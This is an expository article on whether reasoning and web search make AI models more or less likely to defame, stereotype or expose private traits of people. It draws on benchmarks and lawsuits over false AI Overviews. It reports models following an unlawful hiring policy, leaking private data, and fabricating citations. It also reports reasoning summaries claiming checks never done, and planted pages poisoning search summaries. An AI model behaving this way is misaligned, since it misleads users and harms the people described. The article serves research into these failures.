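A model that rejects every false premise can still harm someone, because users also ask for guesses and opinions, such as why a politician really quit or whether a local builder is honest. A false-answer rate can't measure most replies to such questions, and there is little direct evidence on how reasoning affects them. Most of the relevant experiments use invented people, anonymous records, word lists or artificial worlds instead of named people.

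### Opinions that imply facts

Suppose that Desmond Arkwell, an invented charity director, resigned in March 2021, six weeks before auditors criticised the charity's accounts. A model could describe him at three levels:

- "Arkwell resigned in March 2021" is a factual claim, which the charity's minutes can confirm.
- "He resigned because he knew what the auditors would find" is a speculative claim. The dates fit it, but they fit an illness or a better job just as well.
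- "Arkwell is dishonest" is an evaluative claim.

The last sentence mentions no event, yet most readers would assume that he had lied or hidden something. If he did neither, the sentence conveys a falsehood without stating it. A model does less harm if it gives its grounds, for example that he left shortly before a critical audit, because readers can then see how weak the grounds are. Giving grounds doesn't help if they are false, as Starbuck alleges of the criminal record that Gemma cited when it described him as dangerous.

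The tests used for biographies handle such verdicts badly. A claim-by-claim checker would confirm the resignation and the audit, then either skip the verdict as an opinion or count it as one more unsupported claim.

Reasoning could plausibly help here, because a reasoning trace can include innocent explanations, the observation that the dates prove nothing, and a rule against baseless accusations. But a trace can also link the resignation to the audit, treat the link as established, and build a persuasive story around it. When gpt-oss-20b guessed the year of John Mylopoulos's fellowship, its trace similarly turned a "maybe" into a confident answer.

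### Teaching a model to reason about rules

OpenAI has trained models to use their reasoning in the first way. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which the company used for o1 and its successors. Earlier methods used written safety policies only to label training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policies:

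1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each practice conversation, it puts the relevant policy in the system prompt and has the model respond. The resulting traces refer to the policy. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters the responses.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. The model thereby learns to recall the policy and apply it without seeing it.
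4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a model with access to the policies helps score new responses.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website. The model decodes the request in its reasoning trace, checks it against the policy and refuses. If a policy covered accusations against private individuals, a model trained this way might decline to call Arkwell dishonest. The method can't help with harms the developer's policies leave out.

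o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests, and it also refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 differed from all three in its training as well as in its reasoning, and the published results don't separate out requests about named people.

In the GPT-5 system card's tests of requests involving personal data, gpt-5-thinking did slightly worse than o3 on the ordinary personal-data category and slightly better on a restricted category. OpenAI considers neither difference statistically significant. Both models reason, so comparing them doesn't test whether reasoning helps. There was also little room for a difference, because OpenAI's recent models are close to perfect on this older test.

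Another test in the card includes models that don't reason. OpenAI combined requests for abuse, disinformation or hate with known tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The reasoning models gave unsafe responses less often (0.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 0.5% for o3) than the models that don't reason (2.2% for gpt-5-main and 1.9% for GPT-4o). However, these are separate models, and abuse covers much more than attacks on real people.

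### The same rules with more reasoning

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the same rules at different effort settings. They wrote 1,000 fictional conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas, including defamation, privacy and discrimination. The model read each conversation with a written policy and listed every rule the chatbot had broken.

The policies came in three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the rules were independent of each other. At the second, some rules created exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions. For example, a privacy policy might require written consent only when a researcher wants to include location data. The third level restated such policies in invented terms that the model had to learn from the prompt.

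Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct lists. If a chatbot had broken six rules, a list that missed one earned half a point. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to extra high made little difference at the first level, but increased its score by 5.5 points at the second and 14.5 at the third. Longer reasoning evidently helps when a model has to work out how rules interact, as it would with a defamation policy with exceptions for public figures or fair reports of a trial.

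Even so, at its highest setting GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in only 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. It sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or denied, as one the chatbot had endorsed. This mistake matters particularly for defamation, because a model that makes it can't reliably tell "prosecutors alleged that Arkwell stole" from "Arkwell stole."

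Zhang and colleagues compared effort levels across all ten areas combined, so the gain on defamation alone could be larger or smaller. It is also easier to be dispassionate when spotting a broken rule in someone else's conversation than when following that rule while trying to satisfy a user.

When models had to respond to harmful requests themselves, reasoning made some of them less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched reasoning on and off in four sizes of Qwen3. They took harmful requests from two public collections. One was AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, which Zhang and colleagues had adapted for their ten areas. With reasoning on, the share of final answers that gave substantial help with a harmful request rose at every size:

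| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

The differences were statistically significant for the three smaller models. The rates combine all kinds of harm, and they measure how models respond when a user asks for something harmful, such as a smear, not how often a model makes an accusation unprompted. Still, they compare each model with itself, which OpenAI's o1 results did not. The two results are compatible if reasoning makes a model safer mainly when its developer has trained it to reason about safety rules.

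### When the instructions are the problem

A model may also face instructions that conflict with the law. US employment law restricts what interviewers may ask job applicants about matters such as disability, religion and pregnancy. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had models choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, 50 of them unlawful. In one condition, the prompt contained an invented company policy requiring interviewers to assess candidates on personal matters. For this condition, the table shows the average percentage of chosen questions that were unlawful.

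| Model | Little or no reasoning | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4 | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 20.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 22.8 |

Low-effort reasoning clearly increased the share of unlawful questions for Gemini and Qwen3, compared with little or no reasoning. High effort caused no further increase for Qwen3 and reversed about half of the increase for Gemini. Sonnet's increase from no reasoning to low effort was not statistically significant, and Nghiem and colleagues had to change its randomness setting when they switched reasoning on. In some responses, Sonnet refused the task and cited employment law.

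Without the company policy or any other pressure, all three models chose almost no unlawful questions, whether they reasoned or not. They could apparently identify the questions to avoid, but two of them gave more weight to the policy when they reasoned. The policy also influenced people, though less than it influenced Gemini or Qwen3. Under the policy, 11.6% of the questions chosen by human resources professionals who passed the attention checks were unlawful.

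Niimi found something similar with journal articles, where reasoning made models follow an impossible instruction more closely but answer less truthfully. An employer could use the answers to these questions to guess at an applicant's health or faith, although choosing a question isn't the same as judging a candidate.

### Explaining why something happened

A guess about motive is a claim about causes, and *HalluWorld* found that reasoning affected causal questions differently from perceptual ones. Its simplest worlds are small maps, described in text, with hazards such as fire and flooding. A program runs each world, so the right answer to every question is known. Perceptual questions ask what is on the map, while causal questions ask what an event will lead to, such as which squares will be passable once the water has spread. The table gives error rates as percentages, first without reasoning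 and then with medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Perceptual questions | Causal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 → 1.1 | 19.7 → 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 20.1 → 25.2 |

*HalluWorld* offers a possible explanation. The answer to a perceptual question is already in the text, so careful rereading helps. For a causal question, the model has to fill in intermediate steps, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to invent plausible but false ones. If someone asked why Arkwell resigned, the model could similarly connect the resignation to the audit through steps that each seem reasonable, although no evidence links the two events.

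The pattern didn't hold in *HalluWorld*'s other settings. On causal questions about chess positions, reasoning lowered the error rate from 49% to 44% for Claude Sonnet, from 50% to 48% for Claude Opus, and from 43% to 1% for GPT-5.5. In a third setting, models answered questions about long records of computer commands. Sonnet's overall accuracy rose from 79.2% without reasoning to 86.2% at maximum effort, and it improved on every type of question.

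None of these worlds contains real people, and a model could work out the answers to all the causal questions, but Arkwell's motive may not be discoverable. The closest equivalent in *HalluWorld* is the set of questions that can't be answered from the evidence, where the correct response is to say so. In the maps, reasoning made almost no difference to how the Claude models handled these questions. In the computer records, GPT-5.5 did worse on them at low, medium and extra-high effort than without reasoning, but did best at high effort. Even the strongest models got nearly a quarter of them wrong. More reasoning therefore didn't reliably get models to say that the evidence was insufficient.

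### Guessing who is guilty

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, asks such unanswerable questions about people. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the test for the Philippines, explains that each question describes two people from different social groups. In an invented example, a wallet goes missing from a waiting room where a banker and a homeless man had been sitting, and the question asks who took it. The choices are the banker, the homeless man and "unknown". "Unknown" is correct because there is too little information to tell. Another version adds a sentence or two that reveals the culprit.

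In *BiasTrace* (2026), models rarely guessed when the description was ambiguous, with error rates of 0.16–2.28%. GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers matched the stereotype less often at medium reasoning effort than at low, but it made so few errors that the practical difference is small. When the description identified the culprit, error rates rose to 7–29%, mostly because the models still chose "unknown". This excessive caution is much less harmful to the people described than a wrong guess.

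These results are encouraging, though BBQ makes restraint easy by listing "unknown" as an option. A user who asks an open question about a neighbour doesn't offer that option. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) also identifies two failures in reasoning traces on BBQ, repeating a stereotype and bringing in irrelevant information. Both resemble the persuasive story built from weak evidence.

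In a less direct test of stereotypes, reasoning made some models much less biased. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to pair each word in a list with one of two groups. For example, a model might pair each of several words about careers and families with either "Ben" or "Julia". To score a response, they added the share of career words paired with Ben to the share of family words paired with Julia, then subtracted 1. A fully stereotyped response scores 1, and an even split scores 0. The table gives averages over 15 stereotypes.

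| Comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, off and on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off and on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with and without a prompt to reason | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the drop is large and comes from a single model, unlike the GPT drop. The changes for Gemini and Llama were not significant. Across the models, reasoning had its largest effect on the association between race and guilt, the stereotype most relevant to false accusations.

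Apsel and Jones then tested words that are neutral in meaning but tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". Reasoning did not produce a similar reduction for these words. The models may therefore have adjusted their answers because they detected a sensitive subject, rather than relying less on associations in general. If so, a model might avoid an obvious stereotype in a word list but still be influenced by a subtler one when judging a particular person.

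Hiring tests come closer to such opinions. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models assessed anonymised résumés, some with added details that hinted at a candidate's background but had nothing to do with the job. An unbiased model would prefer the altered résumé to the original half the time in one task, and give all 41 résumés for a job the same score in another. Asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, although the effect varied between models. These requests were made through prompts, not a reasoning setting, and writing a justification may affect a verdict differently from reasoning in a trace. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a model judges people more fairly whenever it has to explain itself.

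### Inferring private traits

Models can also guess at private matters such as someone's health, religion or finances. Reasoning can improve guesses about individuals when the model has enough information about them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict how individual people had answered survey questions. When the models had the most information about each person, reasoning raised the correlation between predictions and real answers in every comparison. The best result, from Qwen 3, rose from 0.504 to 0.590, but reasoning took 21 times as long. That correlation still leaves about two thirds of the variation in answers unexplained, so a confident statement about any one person could easily be wrong.

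A correct guess can be as harmful as a false one if it exposes something private, and a model can expose a trait without naming it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that handled routine messages, such as hotel bookings, for invented users. Telling GPT-6.1-Sol to protect privacy cut the share of cases in which it named a sensitive trait from 10.3% to zero. But another model, given three guesses, could still identify the trait from clues in the replies in about 25% of cases, after a correction for lucky guesses. For instance, asking for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast suggests diabetes. These figures compare prompts, not reasoning settings, but they show that a rule against stating something may not stop a model from implying it.

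The trace can also expose private information. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that reasoning models with access to private data tended to repeat it freely in their traces, even when told to be discreet in both the trace and the answer. A product that shows users the trace could therefore reveal a detail that the final answer leaves out. Leaks in the answers were not simply a result of leaks in the traces, so cleaning up the traces wouldn't necessarily stop them.

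*Beyond Refusal* (2026) compares Qwen-3-8B with reasoning on and off. Under ordinary instructions to be helpful, the model leaked sensitive information 84% of the time with reasoning and 74% without it. The paper suggests that reasoning helps the model combine harmless public facts into a guess about something sensitive. When the model edited its own answers for safety, leakage fell to 42% with reasoning and 47% without it. Reasoning also raised the average usefulness rating of the edited answers from 4.03 to 4.61.

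*Beyond Refusal* concludes that reasoning amplifies whatever goal the instructions set. Its evidence comes from one small model, which is weak support for such a general claim, but several of the other results are consistent with it. With more reasoning, GPT-5.5 applied complicated safety policies better, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B followed an unlawful company policy more closely. Someone who asks a chatbot why a neighbour resigned is unlikely to add an instruction to be fair to the neighbour, so the developer would have to include one.

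## When the model can search the web

A model that can search the web can look for a report of a neighbour's resignation instead of guessing the reason for it. In a closed-book test, a longer reasoning trace can only rework stored knowledge, which is why Zhao and colleagues could prove a limit on its benefits. With search, the model can use the extra tokens to try another query, open another page or compare conflicting accounts. With web access, ChatGPT might have summarised the legal complaint instead of falsely accusing Mark Walters.

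### More reasoning with and without search

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find and often require combining several documents. The test comes with a fixed collection of documents, so changes to the live web don't affect the results. The model answered at several levels of reasoning, with and without the search tool. The table shows how its results with search changed with the level of reasoning. The last two rows can be calculated from the first two.

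| GPT-5 mini with search | Less reasoning (%) | More reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.2 | 53.0 |
| False | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Abstained | 42.2 | 39.0 |
| Share of attempts that were false | 28.7 | 13.1 |

Without search, the model wrote nearly 20 times as much reasoning, but its accuracy stayed the same and its false-answer rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

In the closed-book tests, false-answer rates mostly rose and fell with how often a model attempted an answer. Here the model attempted slightly more questions and still gave half as many false answers, so declining more questions can't explain the improvement.

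The paper that introduced the test, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), reports a similar gain for gpt-oss-20b, one of the models that had given more false answers when it reasoned longer without search. With search, its accuracy rose from 13.4% at low effort to 34.6% at high. At high effort it also searched about 24 times per question instead of 2, and found 49% of the relevant documents instead of 17%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the additional searches, and a product that limits searches might not get it. One of the two search engines compared in *BrowseComp-Plus* also gave better results than the other at every effort level.

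Neither experiment has separate scores for questions about people. The test's questions can also be answered from the collection, whereas there may be no page that confirms or refutes a rumour about a private person. OpenAI's results with browsing on can't isolate the effect of reasoning on statements about people, because they cover ordinary ChatGPT prompts and compare separate models.

### People who share a name

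After finding a page, a model still has to work out whom it is about. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, had a concert cancelled in December 2025. He alleged in a lawsuit, described in National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), that community members had complained after seeing a Google AI Overview, the AI-generated summary above search results. The summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. According to Global News, he later learned that the claims came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. The First Nation that had booked him apologised and said it had acted on incorrect information.

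MacIsaac ended the suit on 29 July 2026, according to Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, so no court ruled on his allegations. By May, Google had removed the false claims, but his name still appeared next to the crimes because a search for the other man's offences returned a warning that people had wrongly linked them to the musician.

Search may be especially risky for someone with no public profile. Suppose 20 people share the invented name Tobias Fennimore. One was convicted of fraud in a trial that ten newspapers covered, and the other 19 have never been in the news. A search for the name returns ten accurate articles, all about the same man. If a user is equally likely to mean any of the 20, there is only a 5% chance that the articles are about the right person. A model that treats them as ten confirmations will become more confident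 with no more reason to be. Longer reasoning would help if the model used it to compare ages, towns and occupations, or to ask the user which Fennimore they meant.

The wording of a search can make such confusion worse. A Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against Google over AI Overviews that wrongly linked two publishers to scams (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). The false summaries appeared when people searched for the companies and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam". The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies. The case concerns businesses, but adding "scam" or "arrest" to a person's name could also act as a leading question.

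### Search results that mislead

In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can cope with search results that are conflicting, outdated or irrelevant. They wrote 254 questions that tend to produce such results, and 58.3% of them require the model to tell similar people, things or events apart. For the hardest set, they kept 111 questions that several non-reasoning models had failed in all of their 10 to 15 attempts.

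On this hardest set, GPT-5 with search answered 43.2% of the questions correctly at its best effort setting. With more reasoning, the accuracy of GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models didn't reliably improve, and often levelled off or fell early. This test and BrowseComp-Plus pose different difficulties, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. More searching can solve the problem when the main difficulty is finding the right document, but it may only turn up more wrong pages when the first ones are wrong yet plausible.

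Search lowered the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from 22.4% to 11.0% on the full set of 254 questions, and from 23.0% to 10.8% on the questions about telling similar entities apart. It raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the full set from 16.9% to 60.2%. GPT-5 mini used ChatGPT's built-in search, whereas Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into R1's prompt, so R1 had to work with those results, however misleading, and couldn't use its reasoning to plan a better search.

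That may explain part of the difference, but GPT-5 mini is also newer and may have had access to the questions, which were already public. The accuracy scores also don't show how many of R1's failures were false answers rather than abstentions. For someone with a common name, that number would matter more than the drop in accuracy.

### Keene v. Google

A summary can also link to a page that doesn't contain the claim. James Keene, an author and television producer, alleges that Google's AI Overviews included such links in statements about him. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and was sentenced to ten years. He worked as an FBI informant in prison in return for a pardon, gathering evidence against a suspected serial killer. His conviction later came off his record, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*.

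Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the court's account of Jimmy Keene's complaint about at least four AI Overviews from May and June 2025. He alleges that three of them falsely described him as serving a life sentence without parole, in one case for murder. The searches, "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive", were not about any crime. Each Overview linked to a Wikipedia page as its source, but the page did not contain the false statements.

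The ruling does not establish how the errors arose. The system may have attached details about the murder suspect to Keene, since accounts of the case mention both men. ChatGPT made a similar mistake about Brian Hood. A model can confuse two people with different names if they appear in the same story.

On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed Keene's claims over the three life-sentence Overviews to proceed. The claim over the fourth, which described him as convicted of drug trafficking, did not go forward. As in Starbuck's case, the ruling doesn't mean Keene has proved his allegations.

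Google argued that a disclaimer warned users about mistakes and that users could easily check the linked article. Durkin answered that the parties disagree about whether any disclaimer appeared, and that the cases Google cited did not show that a link to accurate information cancels out a defamatory statement. He thought a citation could even discourage checking, because it makes the Overview look like a summary of facts from the source. He also distinguished the case from *Walters*, reasoning that someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts rather than a chatbot's work.

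Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny, it alleges that false Overviews continued to appear until late September 2026. One from June 2026 allegedly repeated the life sentence, about a year after Google had apologised to him for the earlier errors. Another allegedly combined his real ten-year sentence with a weapons offence, though Keene says he was never charged with one. A reader who checked the length of the sentence might then believe the rest. Keene must prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he stresses in the complaint that he reported the errors to Google three times in 2025. Google had not yet responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny covered it on 15 October.

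These allegations remain unproven. The case also doesn't show how much reasoning, if any, the system used before it generated the Overviews. In principle, misreading a page is one of the easier errors for a model to correct by reasoning, because the right answer is in its input, as it was for the perceptual questions in *HalluWorld*. But the model has to compare its draft with the linked page to catch the error, and a longer reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that it will.

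### Pages that are false

Careful reading doesn't help if the page is false. US prosecutors allege that an Oregon man posed as an NFL player to defraud women. They say he flooded the web with false information about himself, which Google's AI later repeated as fact (Prada, 2026, *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI*). He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*).

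Those planted claims were flattering, but someone could plant an accusation against an enemy in the same way. A model that reasoned for longer might look for an official team list and find that the man wasn't on it, or it might find five more planted pages and treat the story as well supported. The outcome would depend on whether the model just counts pages or looks for independent sources, and a higher effort setting doesn't ensure that it looks for them.

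### Links that don't support the claim

Models that search the web sometimes cite made-up web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compares eight models that use search with two deep research agents, which run many searches before writing a long report. Made-up addresses accounted for 4.8% of the links from the search models and 10.7% of those from the agents.

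The agents differed greatly, however. Google's, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced an average of 113 links per query and made up 13.3% of them, or about 15. OpenAI's produced 41 and made up 3.5%, or between one and two. The paper suggests that errors may accumulate over many steps of research. It also suggests that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. If so, a simple rule like that can matter more than the amount of research. The comparison can't show the effect of reasoning effort, because the systems differ in many other ways.

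Higher reasoning effort did produce more verifiable references in an experiment on one model without search. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 scientific papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They looked for each reference in bibliographic databases. At low effort, 78.3% of references matched a real publication's title and authors closely enough to count as verified, compared with 84.8% at high effort. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, though some of those references may be to real publications missing from the databases.

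This result is more favorable to closed-book reasoning than most of those from Zhao and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the model had to supply 20 references at either setting. Longer reasoning couldn't increase the number of attempts, so better recall meant fewer bad references. A chatbot asked about a private individual may be free to abstain, so longer reasoning could lead it to attempt more answers.

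Mobini and colleagues tested whether the references exist, not whether they support a particular claim. An accusation with a link to a real newspaper article would pass such a check even if the article were about someone else or reported an acquittal. The reasoning summaries shown to users don't solve this problem. At high effort, GPT-5.5's summaries more often described checking authors, titles and whether a publication existed, although the model had no tool for looking them up. At a given effort level, summaries that described more checking did not consistently come with more verifiable references. Users should still open the source for an accusation, even when the summary describes the model checking it.
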